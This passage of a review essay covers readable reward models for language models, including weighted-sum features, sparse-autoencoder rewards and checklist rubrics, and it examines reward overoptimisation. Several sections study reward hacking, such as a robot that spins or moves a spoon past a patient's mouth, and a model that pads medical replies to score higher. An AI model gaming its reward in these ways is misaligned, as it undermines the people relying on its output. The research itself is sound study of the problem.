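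The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for homes. Participants also identified their weights and method more accurately than outsiders who saw the same choices and were paid for correct guesses, so their reports probably drew on some direct knowledge. But only 35% to 47% of participants identified their whole method correctly, compared with 17% by chance.

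This suggests that people's reports are a better guide to which features a reward needs than to how it should combine them. The study's methods were a weighted sum and simplified versions of it, so the results do not show whether people can tell that one feature changes the importance of another. The results also may not apply to moral choices.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise*, analysed the kidney allocation choices of 404 people over three to five sessions and asked those who completed all five to describe their method. The people with the most consistent answers gave scores for feature importance that matched their fitted models least well. They seemed to use few features but report several more as important. But the difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it disappeared when participants ranked the features instead of scoring them.

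### Shortcuts that people might reject

On average, participants in that study changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Some also relied on fewer features in later sessions. If they were tired, a reward model should probably follow the earlier choices, made when they were still considering everything, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. The researchers conclude that choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and recommend also collecting people's reasons.

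The reasons participants gave in interviews can help distinguish rules they endorse from shortcuts. The participant who treated one dependent and two alike gave a moral argument for doing so and would probably want a reward model to reflect it. Another participant, who chose by years of life "in a spot of indecisiveness", might well reject that shortcut as a general policy.

Cousins and colleagues note that excluding violations of their axioms may align an AI system with an idealised version of a person's reasoning rather than their actual reasoning, and they see merit in both aims. A system that predicts a doctor's decisions must model the doctor's shortcuts, even the bad ones, but one that helps allocate kidneys should use a shortcut only if the people it represents would defend it. The parents who suspected they favoured patients with children wanted help correcting that tendency, so a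 reward model that reproduced it perfectly would not give them the help they wanted.

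## Language-model reward models built from readable features

The kidney studies described each patient with four to six numbers. A chatbot's reply comes with no such list, so someone has to turn the text into features before a weighted sum can score it. Several research groups have given that job to a language model. It computes a set of features, each meant to be something a person can understand, and a simple formula combines them:

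r(prompt, reply) = Σ weightᵢ × featureᵢ(prompt, reply)

The features may be patterns found inside the language model, ticks on a checklist, or answers to questions such as "Is this reply factually correct?"

### Interactions inside the features

This formula is linear, but that restricts only the last step, which combines the features. When the chatbot has to explain what a star is to a scientist and to a five-year-old, no fixed weight on a count of technical terms suits both of them. If the designer replaces the count with a language model's rating of how well the level of detail suits the person asking, a single positive weight works for both, because the rating already accounts for the interaction between detail and person. But nobody can read how the language model handles that interaction, as they could if it were written in the formula.

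An ordinary reward model also computes its reward as a weighted sum of features, but training on preferences shapes those features, and nobody names them. In a readable version, the designer decides most of what the features mean in advance, so the hypothesis class is roughly the set of weighted sums of those features. Unlike ArmoRM, the next few models use the same weights for every prompt.

### Compositional preference models

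In an early example, *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) asked a language model to rate each reply from 1 to 10 on 13 features, including helpfulness, factuality, relevance, readability and repetitiveness. They added the reply's length as a fourteenth feature, then learned the feature weights by logistic regression on the differences between two replies' scores. Some of the rating questions take context into account. For example, the readability question asks whether the reply is easy to read and not too technical for the person who asked.

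The researchers sampled 20,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets, HH-RLHF (conversations with an AI assistant) and SHP (replies to online posts). For a fair comparison, they used the same three-billion-parameter language model, Flan-T5-XL, both to rate the features and as the basis of a standard reward model. Each reward model picked the best of 16 replies, and another language model, Claude 2, compared the pick with a random reply from the same 16. The table shows how often Claude 2 preferred the pick.

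| Reward model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 features, rated by GPT-3.5 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| 14 features, rated by Flan-T5-XL | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Standard, based on Flan-T5-XL | 0.588 | 0.564 |
| Standard, trained by others on much more data | 0.829 | 0.619 |

On HH-RLHF, the readable model did far better than the standard model of the same size. On SHP, the difference was only 0.016, well within the standard errors of about 0.04. The last row suggests that the standard model was limited mainly by estimation error from too little data, and Go and colleagues suggest much the same.

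Adding features together apparently contributes little to this result. With helpfulness as the only feature, the Flan-T5 version still won 0.707 of its comparisons, achieving about 86% of the full model's improvement over chance. Six features reached 0.754 and all 14 reached 0.742, but these differences are within the margin of error. So most of the improvement comes from asking a language model one broad question, "Is this reply helpful?" The question is easy to read, but the rating can depend on anything in the reply, in any combination.

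The researchers also tested the effect of stronger selection. They trained two reward models of each kind on separate halves of the data, used the first to select the best of up to 256 replies, and compared the two models' scores for that reply. If the first model had scored the reply highly because of a quirk in its training data, the second would score it lower. The gap between the two scores was much larger for standard reward models than for the readable ones, which gave consistent scores after about 500 comparisons.

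In a second test, an existing reward model supplied all the labels, so its scores served as the true reward. As selection got stronger, the readable model's average score and the average true reward mostly rose together, with rank correlations of 0.926 on HH-RLHF and 0.928 on SHP. For the standard model the correlations were 0.665 and 0.057, so on SHP raising its score had almost no consistent relation to the true reward. The readable model did better even though its smaller hypothesis class was probably misspecified, since the labels came from a neural network whose scores need not be a weighted sum of these 14 features.

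The win rates deserve some caution because no people took part in the judging. Go and colleagues used a judge that was not one of the models that had rated the features. But they told it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, which correspond closely to four of the 13 features, and this may have favoured the readable model. AI judges' preferences can also differ from people's. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared users' votes on data analyses with those of three AI judges. Users picked the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the judges did on average, while the judges more often favoured analyses with more tool calls and generated files.

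The fitted weights are also less informative than they look. With GPT-3.5's ratings, helpfulness has the largest weight on HH-RLHF (0.246) and readability has a weight of 0.184. With Flan-T5's ratings of the same data, helpfulness drops to 0.037 and readability becomes −0.120. Most of the features are positively correlated, so very different sets of weights can fit the data about equally well. The feature names can also be misleading. The largest weight in the Flan-T5 version, 0.420, belongs to "fail-to-consider-context", but a 10 on this feature means that the reply takes the context into account.

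### Features found by a sparse autoencoder

Instead of writing questions, researchers can look for features that a language model already computes. At each layer, the model represents a text as a list of several thousand numbers, called its hidden state. The individual numbers rarely mean anything recognisable, because each one helps to represent many concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, then tries to rebuild the original:

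features = TopK(E × (hidden state − offset))

reconstruction = D × features + offset

E and D are tables of learned weights, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the hidden state and its reconstruction. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, but they hope that limiting the autoencoder to a few entries at a time will make each entry stand for one concept. To name a feature, they usually show another language model the passages that activate it and ask for a description. *SAFER* (2025) uses an autoencoder to inspect a trained reward model, but an autoencoder can also be part of the reward model itself.

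Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM from the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They trained an autoencoder on its middle layer using 50 million passages of web text. The autoencoder converts the layer's 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features, at most 192 of which are active at once. They then removed the upper half of the language model and computed the reward as a weighted sum of the features, so each reward has at most 192 terms. Finally, they froze the autoencoder's encoder and trained the weights and the lower half of the language model on 80,000 preference comparisons.

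SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model, and 66.5 for ArmoRM. SARM has 4.3 billion parameters, while the other two have 7.5 billion each. Most of its lead over Skywork comes from one of the benchmark's six categories, questions with several acceptable answers, where it scored 79.6 against 71.7. It scored slightly lower than Skywork on factuality and about three points lower on safety. Two smaller versions of SARM scored 62.5 and 64.2, but the researchers list no ordinary reward model of that size for comparison.

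Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score from 73.6 to 68.4, so SARM's result depends on the autoencoder's training. Zhang and colleagues don't report a score for an ordinary linear layer on the same 4,096 numbers, which would show whether using sparse features lowers accuracy. The lower half of the language model also kept learning from the preference data, so it could learn new interactions and change what activates each feature, even though the final sum stayed linear.

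*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and uses an existing autoencoder to choose 256 directions in its hidden state. Half belong to features active more often in preferred replies, and half to features active more often in rejected ones. The reward model measures how strongly a reply's hidden state points in each direction, then combines the 256 measurements using a small neural network with 512 hidden units. This network can represent interactions between the measurements, but no single weight gives a feature's contribution.

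With 1,000 labelled examples and the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, SparseRM was the most accurate of the reward models tested on truthfulness and beat most of them on two safety datasets, with less than 1% as many trained parameters. Liu and colleagues also used each reward model to filter training data for a chatbot. On one of the safety datasets, the chatbot preferred the safer reply in 79.9% of pairs after filtering with SparseRM, 78.7% after filtering with a standard reward model, and 78.1% without filtering.

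### Whether the labels are accurate

SARM's published examples give some reason to doubt its feature labels. GPT-4o described one negatively weighted feature as derogatory, offensive or illegal content, but the passages that activate it include advice to live frugally and use aliases, and a mild joke about an American, a Briton and a German in a bar. A feature labelled "ethical considerations" activates on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The same sentence about reusable code is an example for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to match human concepts and that some have unclear meanings.

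A feature's label can also fit the examples examined but fail on other text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a feature that identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but performed close to chance on French text, because it did not respond to the French phrase. If a reward model gave this feature a weight, the label would mislead anyone who expected the phrase to earn the same reward in another language. Another feature picked out Italian subjects very accurately, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

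Broader categories are somewhat more reliable. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort autoencoder features into those about style, such as formatting and punctuation, and those about concepts such as honesty and safety. Agreement with human labels ranged from 0.448 to 0.764, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then trained a small network to fit preference data by turning these features up or down inside a chatbot. The fit worsened much more when they switched off the network's changes to style features than when they switched off its changes to honesty and safety features. In the larger of two chatbots, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67 without the honesty and safety changes. If the categories are roughly right, much of what a model learns from this preference dataset is how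 to present its answers.

### What the features leave out

An autoencoder's reconstruction is never exact, and SparseRM ignores most of the hidden state as well. Does the discarded part contain anything that matters for preferences? Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on the entire hidden state:

| Input to the reward model | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
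| Entire hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Autoencoder's sparse features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

Discarding everything outside the 256 directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. Chatbots trained on data filtered by the restricted version did 0.3 to 1.2 points better, perhaps because the discarded part includes patterns that don't carry over from the training data to a chatbot's own replies. However, the third row shows that directions chosen at random, which have no readable meaning, came within one to three points in accuracy. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a reward model works through the concepts named in its feature labels.

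The last row shows a larger loss. The sparse features themselves gave lower accuracy than measurements along the same directions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to how few features are active for any one reply. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar result for other properties of text. On 113 classification tasks, simple classifiers did worse on average with sparse features than with the full hidden state, including when data were scarce or noisy. Their classifiers improved when the autoencoder allowed more features to be active, so sparser autoencoders discard some useful information. That information could be fine detail about familiar concepts or entire concepts that the autoencoder never learned, and these results don't show which.

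### Rubrics as weighted sums

The features in a rubric reward are items on a checklist. For a medical question, the checklist might include recommending emergency care, naming the likely cause and avoiding unnecessary tests. An AI judge marks each item, and the reward is the weighted sum of the marks divided by the highest possible total. Developers use such rewards to train language models on tasks where no program can check the answer. Since each prompt usually has its own checklist, the reward can depend on the prompt in any way. Within one checklist, however, an item's contribution to the reward can't depend on how the other items are marked.

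Some known problems concern only the weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that, with equal weights, several minor items about style can outweigh an essential one about factual correctness, and overlapping items count the same thing twice. Better weights can fix both problems. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that equal weights do not give items equal influence if the judge's scores are continuous. If the judge separates good and bad replies by a wider margin on one item than on another, the first item counts for more in the sum.

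Other problems can't be fixed by changing the weights. Suppose a checklist gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of nine pieces of general advice. A reply with all the advice and no ambulance gets 9 points, and a reply that only says to call an ambulance gets 5. Raising the first weight to 10 corrects the ranking. But among replies that omit the ambulance, those with more advice still get higher rewards, so a language model that rarely gets the essential item right will learn to add advice. To prevent this, the reward model needs an interaction between the items, so that advice counts only when the essential item is present. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes such an interaction by setting the whole reward to zero if a reply fails any essential item or only partly satisfies two of them.

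### Changing how the items combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests how much the sum matters in practice. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on medical prompts with several versions of the same checklists. An AI judge then scored its replies for coverage, using detailed checklists of the kind used in training, and for appropriateness, using separate criteria written by physicians. The physicians' criteria include, for example, whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text.

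| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter replies | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of items that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by more than five points but cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Changing the weights or limiting the length hardly helped. Grouping the items without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, and having the judge give one score for the whole list recovered slightly more.

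The grouped reward is a sum over small groups of features, the form Fishburn proposed in 1967:

r = Σ weight of group × (1 if every item in the group holds, otherwise 0)

An additive reward, which is a weighted sum, increases by the same amount whenever an item is satisfied, but the grouped reward increases only if the rest of the item's group is also satisfied. If a group has three items and two of them each hold half the time, independently, satisfying the third adds a quarter of the group's weight on average. The researchers saw this difference before any training by editing the untrained model's answers. Mentioning one more checklist item without discussing it raised the additive reward by 7.3 points and lowered the grouped reward by 0.3. Deleting the most important advice lowered either reward by less than one point, so grouping mainly stopped rewarding padding and did little to penalize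 leaving out essential advice.

The full method also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage. A version that gave partial credit within groups did about as well, so the results don't favour a strict "and" rule over other ways of judging items together. Every version remained far below the untrained model on appropriateness. The pattern in dialogue was similar to that in medicine. In science, regrouping alone recovered at most 3.2 points, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5. In writing, the additive reward raised appropriateness by 16 points.

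There is a complication in reading this as a test of linear against nonlinear rewards. In the grouped version, the judge reads a whole group and gives one verdict, so the features change along with the formula. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, come closer to changing the formula alone. They start from a separate judge's score for each item and a map of which items depend on which. Credit for using evidence, for instance, may depend on the facts being right. They compare three ways of combining the scores:

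- A flat sum ignores the dependencies.
- Hard gating removes an item's credit completely if the item it depends on fails.
- Soft gating reduces the credit in proportion to how doubtful the other item is.

Suppose a reply scores 0.9 for evidence and 0.1 for factual accuracy, which is the prerequisite for evidence. The evidence score counts as 0.9 in the flat sum and 0 under hard gating. With soft gating and a strong dependency, a failed prerequisite leaves 20% of the credit, so the evidence score counts as 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

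A language model trained with soft gating averaged 72.6 across benchmarks in medicine, writing and law, compared with 66.4 when trained with the flat sum and 64.0 with hard gating. The order was the same for a second language model. So adding the right interactions helped, but enforcing them too strictly was worse than leaving them out. Lv and colleagues note that hard gating is brittle when the judge makes mistakes. If a judge marks each item correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, a group of five satisfied items passes only 59% of the time. This may be why strict grouping did better in the medical experiment, where the judge gave a single verdict per group and errors on individual items couldn't compound.

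Two other comparisons provide limited evidence about interactions between items. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the items and the judge's marks fixed and found no consistent benefit from weighting the items or combining them in a hierarchy. But if each level of a hierarchy is a weighted average, the result is still a weighted sum of the items. Fan and colleagues got their best rankings by limiting how far extreme scores on one item can move the total. The resulting reward is nonlinear but still additive, because each item's score is transformed separately before the scores are summed. Their test also defines the better reply as the one that satisfies more items, so an interaction could not have improved the ranking by that standard.

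The studies of compositional and autoencoder models do not compare a linear last step with a small network. Go and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used only a linear last step, and Liu and colleagues used a small network in all their main experiments. A fairly simple experiment would be to fit both to the same 14 ratings and see whether the network predicts people's choices any better.

### Whether benchmark accuracy would reveal a lost interaction

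Even that experiment might show only a small difference. In the Moral Machine data, the additive reward got some dilemmas badly wrong but lost little accuracy overall. If 2% of a benchmark's pairs depended on an interaction between features, a reward model that got them all wrong would lose two points. SARM's lead over Skywork is about that large, and a model could easily offset that loss on other pairs.

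A benchmark can also miss the same problems as the reward. In the medical experiment, coverage added up checklist items just as the training reward did, so it rose while the replies got worse by the physicians' criteria.

A tester could look for a particular interaction by using the same two replies with two prompts that should reverse the preference. For example, an astronomer and a child could each ask for an explanation of a star, with one technical reply and one plain reply to choose from. A reward with a fixed weight on technical detail favours the same reply both times, so it gets exactly one of the two comparisons right.

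## What is lost when a restricted reward is optimised

Testers who show the same two replies with different prompts can check only for interactions they already suspect. Optimisation can also reach interactions they don't suspect, because it searches for whatever scores highest, including outcomes that almost never appeared in the comparison data. Suppose one reply in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above all others. About 0.2% of random pairs contain such a reply, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But if a developer samples 1,000 replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, that reply has a 63% chance of having the flaw.

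Some prediction errors do no harm. A reward model that halves every true difference in reward between replies predicts that 81% of people will prefer a reply when 95% do. But it still ranks all replies correctly, so its highest-scoring reply is still the best one.

### Omitted features

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied rewards that leave out something people value. Their model has five premises:

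1. People value several attributes of the world, and more of any one attribute is always better if the others stay the same.
2. The attributes share limited resources, so past some point nobody can raise one without lowering another.
3. Each attribute has a minimum.
4. The reward rises with every attribute it includes, but it omits at least one.
5. The system keeps pushing the reward towards its highest possible value, by whatever route.

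The first theorem is that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute the reward omits is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes. That would increase the reward, so the state would not be final.

One example is a system that recommends online content. In a simplified version, true utility is the sum of two attributes, advertising revenue and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, so revenue² + well-being² can be at most 100. The reward counts only revenue.

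| Stage of optimisation | Revenue (the reward) | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| Best point | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Later | 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first, extra revenue reduces well-being only slightly, and true utility rises. By the end, true utility is lower than at the start, although the reward has increased throughout.

Driving an attribute to its minimum does not always lower utility. If the limit were revenue + well-being ≤ 10, each point of revenue gained would take away one point of well-being, and utility would stay at 10. The second theorem guarantees a loss when, roughly, moving the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, which usually follows from diminishing returns or rising costs. Utility then ends up below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the table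 it can fall only to 0, so the loss is modest. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper (2020) similarly wrote that the system does arbitrarily badly if arbitrarily bad states exist. The conference's meta-review (2020) mentions a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings.

### Omitted interactions

The theorem does not cover a reward that includes every feature but lacks an interaction, because its fourth premise requires a missing attribute. The theorem can also apply when the utility has no interactions, since the simplest conditions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give for a guaranteed loss include an additive utility.

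Leaving out an interaction can still do serious damage, even when the reward includes both features and neither is scarce. In the earlier tea example, a cup is worth 0 plain, 1 with milk, 1 with lemon and −3 with both. If the comparisons come from a café where nobody has tried milk and lemon together, an additive reward that fits the data gives that combination 2 points. A system that optimises this reward will therefore serve the worst tea available.

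If the café instead collects equal numbers of comparisons for all six pairs of cups, the fitted weights for milk and lemon are both about −0.79. The system then serves plain tea, which is only 1 point worse than the best cup. The hypothesis class and the preferences are the same in both cases, so the loss from omitting an interaction depends on which outcomes the data cover and which ones the system can reach.

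### Overoptimisation of neural networks

A neural network can represent the tea preference, but the first set of comparisons contains no information about the fourth cup. Flexible reward models also fail under optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. They then optimised the smaller models' scores while tracking the large model's score, which served as the true reward.

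The true reward first rose and then fell. When the researchers sampled several replies and kept the best, it followed

true reward = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The constant α describes the early gain and β the growing damage. The true reward peaks at d = α / 2β and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the second d.

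Random noise in the reward model would not usually produce this fall. If the model's score were the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed, stronger selection would favour some outputs partly for their noise, but it would still raise the true reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different form or some other kind of error is involved.

Larger reward models and more data led to higher true rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted little better than chance. The smaller models may have been unable to reproduce the large one exactly, so the experiment does not separate approximation error from estimation error.

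Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far optimisation should go for a given amount of data. They proved that

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and risks exploiting errors. More data raises it very slowly, since doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion.

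In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the learned models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest true reward grew approximately with the square root of log M, though log M fitted almost as well for the smallest models.

The bound applies to any method of fitting a reward, so using a larger network does not avoid it. But it assumes that each reply's true reward is independent of the others. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, comparing two replies also provides information about every other reply with the same features. A restricted class might therefore do better than the bound when real preferences have the structure it assumes.

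Capacity also affects which errors a system exploits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as reply length, and correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites evidence that a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimises less than one with 1 billion when trained with these methods.

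### Accurate rewards that lead to bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that increasing the reward model's capacity helped less. They trained neural-network reward models on 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three robot tasks, then trained policies on the learned rewards.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
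|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored these poor policies above the good ones trained on the true reward, so the problem was in the rewards, not the policy training. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun far faster than it had moved in the data. High speed had been slightly correlated with success in the comparisons.

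The feeding robot moved its spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. Nearly all the training examples approached from the front, where the signed distance to the mouth and the absolute distance change together. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. A linear reward on signed distance would always make this mistake. The network could have represented the correct rule, but the training data did little to distinguish that rule from a linear one.

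Tien and colleagues also compared a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units to one with three layers of 256. They measured each one's distance from the true reward on a scale where 0 means equivalent:

| States used for the comparison | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| From the training data | 0.233 | 0.210 |
| Reached during optimisation | 0.598 | 0.707 |

The larger network matched the true reward better on the training states but worse on the states the optimised policy visited. Increasing capacity steadily improved behaviour only in the feeding task with the largest dataset, and it worsened behaviour with the smallest datasets. Results for language models may differ because they start with general knowledge from earlier training. Tien and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, and their 52,326 comparisons came from only 324 trajectories.

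### When a smaller class protects

Removing inputs from a reward model shrinks its hypothesis class, which can help or hurt, as Tien and colleagues' experiments show. In the reaching task, removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds improved performance almost in proportion to the number removed. In the feeding task, removing information about where the food went cut success from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without that information, so only the reward model needed it.

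A restricted class protects against flaws in the reward when its form remains correct beyond the data, because it rules out functions that fit the comparisons by accident. This may be why rewards built from 14 rated features withstood strong selection better than standard reward models. If the form is wrong for outcomes that the system can reach, as with the untried cup of tea, the restriction itself creates the flaw. Accuracy on typical comparisons can be good in both cases, so it cannot show which one applies.

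Results on the itch-scratching task suggest a middle course. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since its last contact, and does not press too hard. The network had all the necessary inputs but failed to learn this interaction, even with more data or more capacity. Adding one feature that recorded whether a scratch had occurred improved performance drastically. Adding the feature "near and hot" to the stove reward is the same remedy.

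Leaving doubtful terms out of a reward is not a safe strategy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a reward unhackable if increasing its expected total can never decrease the expected true total. They consider whether a narrower reward might meet this standard. Aouad and colleagues summarise the result as showing that, except in trivial cases, an unhackable reward must rank policies in the same order as the true reward. The revenue-only reward is narrow but does not meet the standard.

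### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids fitting a separate reward model. It adjusts the policy itself to make preferred replies more probable and rejected ones less so, relative to the starting policy. The policy still implies a reward:

implied reward = β × log(new probability of the reply / original probability)

Here β, often called the temperature, controls how close the policy stays to its starting point. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with reward-based training when the reward class or the policy class may be too small, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

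| True reward in the reward class? | Best policy in the policy class? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
| Yes | No | Reward-based training finds the best available policy; DPO may do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy; reward-based training may do worse |
| No | No | Equal if the two classes are equivalent; otherwise either may do better |

Training a large language model with a short, readable reward is probably closest to the third row. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for linear rewards. If no linear reward matches the true reward, the paper's bound for reward-based training includes the approximation error. DPO also has an extra error, which a lower β reduces. But lowering β increases the error from limited data, so DPO needs enough comparisons to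 benefit.

When the reward is simple and data is limited, reward-based training can outperform DPO. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which only k of d features matter to part of the reward. A reward model that favours few nonzero weights needs on the order of k log d comparisons, while DPO needs on the order of d. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, that is about 92 comparisons against 10,000, ignoring constants. DPO can't exploit the sparsity because its policy must also account for how likely each continuation of a reply is. In tests with a small language model and 1,000 to 9,000 training examples, explicit reward learning did better than DPO's implied reward as data became scarcer.

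When both classes are too small, a version of DPO that collects comparisons of the current policy's replies can beat both standard methods. Shi and colleagues therefore propose judging a reward model by its errors on replies from the policy it produces. That test would have revealed the problem with the spinning robot, which the comparisons from the original data did not.

### Remedies that keep the class small

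Developers most often respond to overoptimisation by limiting how far the policy moves. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping and gave no higher true reward at the same distance from the starting policy. Tien and colleagues tried a penalty for leaving the training data and got worse behaviour, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under their assumptions, a highly capable system that fully optimises a fixed reward will do much worse than an untrained one unless the reward carries an enormous amount of information about people's preferences. For an agent that writes and runs a company's software, they suggest the reward would need millions or billions of terabytes. By comparison, a program of 1,000 characters carries at most 8,000 bits. Their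 calculation assumes that preferences about one group of outcomes reveal nothing about any other group, so it overstates the requirement for preferences with simple regularities.

They also prove that, however little information a reward is allowed to carry, some such reward improves on the untrained system if optimisation is weak enough. The proof does not give a way to find that reward or to decide when to stop optimising. Aouad and colleagues' bound offers some guidance on when to stop, but they tested it with simulated judges and by selecting or reweighting sampled replies rather than training policies.

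Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. The first is to have the system keep every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in a suitably chosen reward is a real gain. In the recommendation example this is safe but useless, because revenue cannot rise unless well-being falls. The second is to update the reward as circumstances change. For example, a designer could reward revenue only until it reaches 7.1. Their guarantee for this second remedy requires a system that wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the reward. For learned rewards, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

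A designer can also keep several rewards that fit the data and judge each outcome by the lowest score they give it, an approach called pessimism. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which pessimism, or an ensemble of reward models, reduced overoptimisation. In the title of one cited paper, Eisenstein and colleagues state that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Aouad and colleagues also cite a 2023 proof by Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao that, for linear rewards, pessimism can succeed where optimising the best-fitting reward fails, if the data cover the relevant options well enough.

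Uncertainty estimates within a misspecified class can fail to reveal the misspecification. With plenty of comparisons among plain tea, tea with milk and tea with lemon, every additive reward that fits gives tea with both a score of 2. Even a pessimistic system, which judges each cup by the lowest score any fitting reward gives it, would therefore choose that cup. Adding a single term for the combination keeps the reward simple and leaves that term's weight undetermined. A pessimistic system would then serve tea with milk or tea with lemon until someone had tasted milk and lemon together.

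## Whether readable rewards help people find and correct errors

The additive tea reward gives 1 point for milk and 1 point for lemon. Anyone who knows tea can read those two numbers, work out that a cup with both would score 2, and object before the system serves one. This is the main argument for accepting a reward that fits people's choices less well: a person can see what the restricted form has lost and put it back. The argument has four premises:

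1. People can tell from a readable reward what it will favour.
2. They notice when it favours the wrong thing.
3. They know what change would fix it.
4. The changed reward leads to better behaviour.

People can repair an error only if all four conditions hold for it. If each condition held for 80% of errors, independently of the others, people would repair about 41% of errors.

Much of the evidence for readable rewards comes from researchers reading their own models. Kalra and Brown found errors in their reward trees by reading them, and Bewley and Lecue debug theirs in case studies. These examples show that a reader can find such errors, but these readers had designed the methods and chosen the cases. Controlled tests in which other people do the reading have had mixed results.

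### Understanding a visible reward

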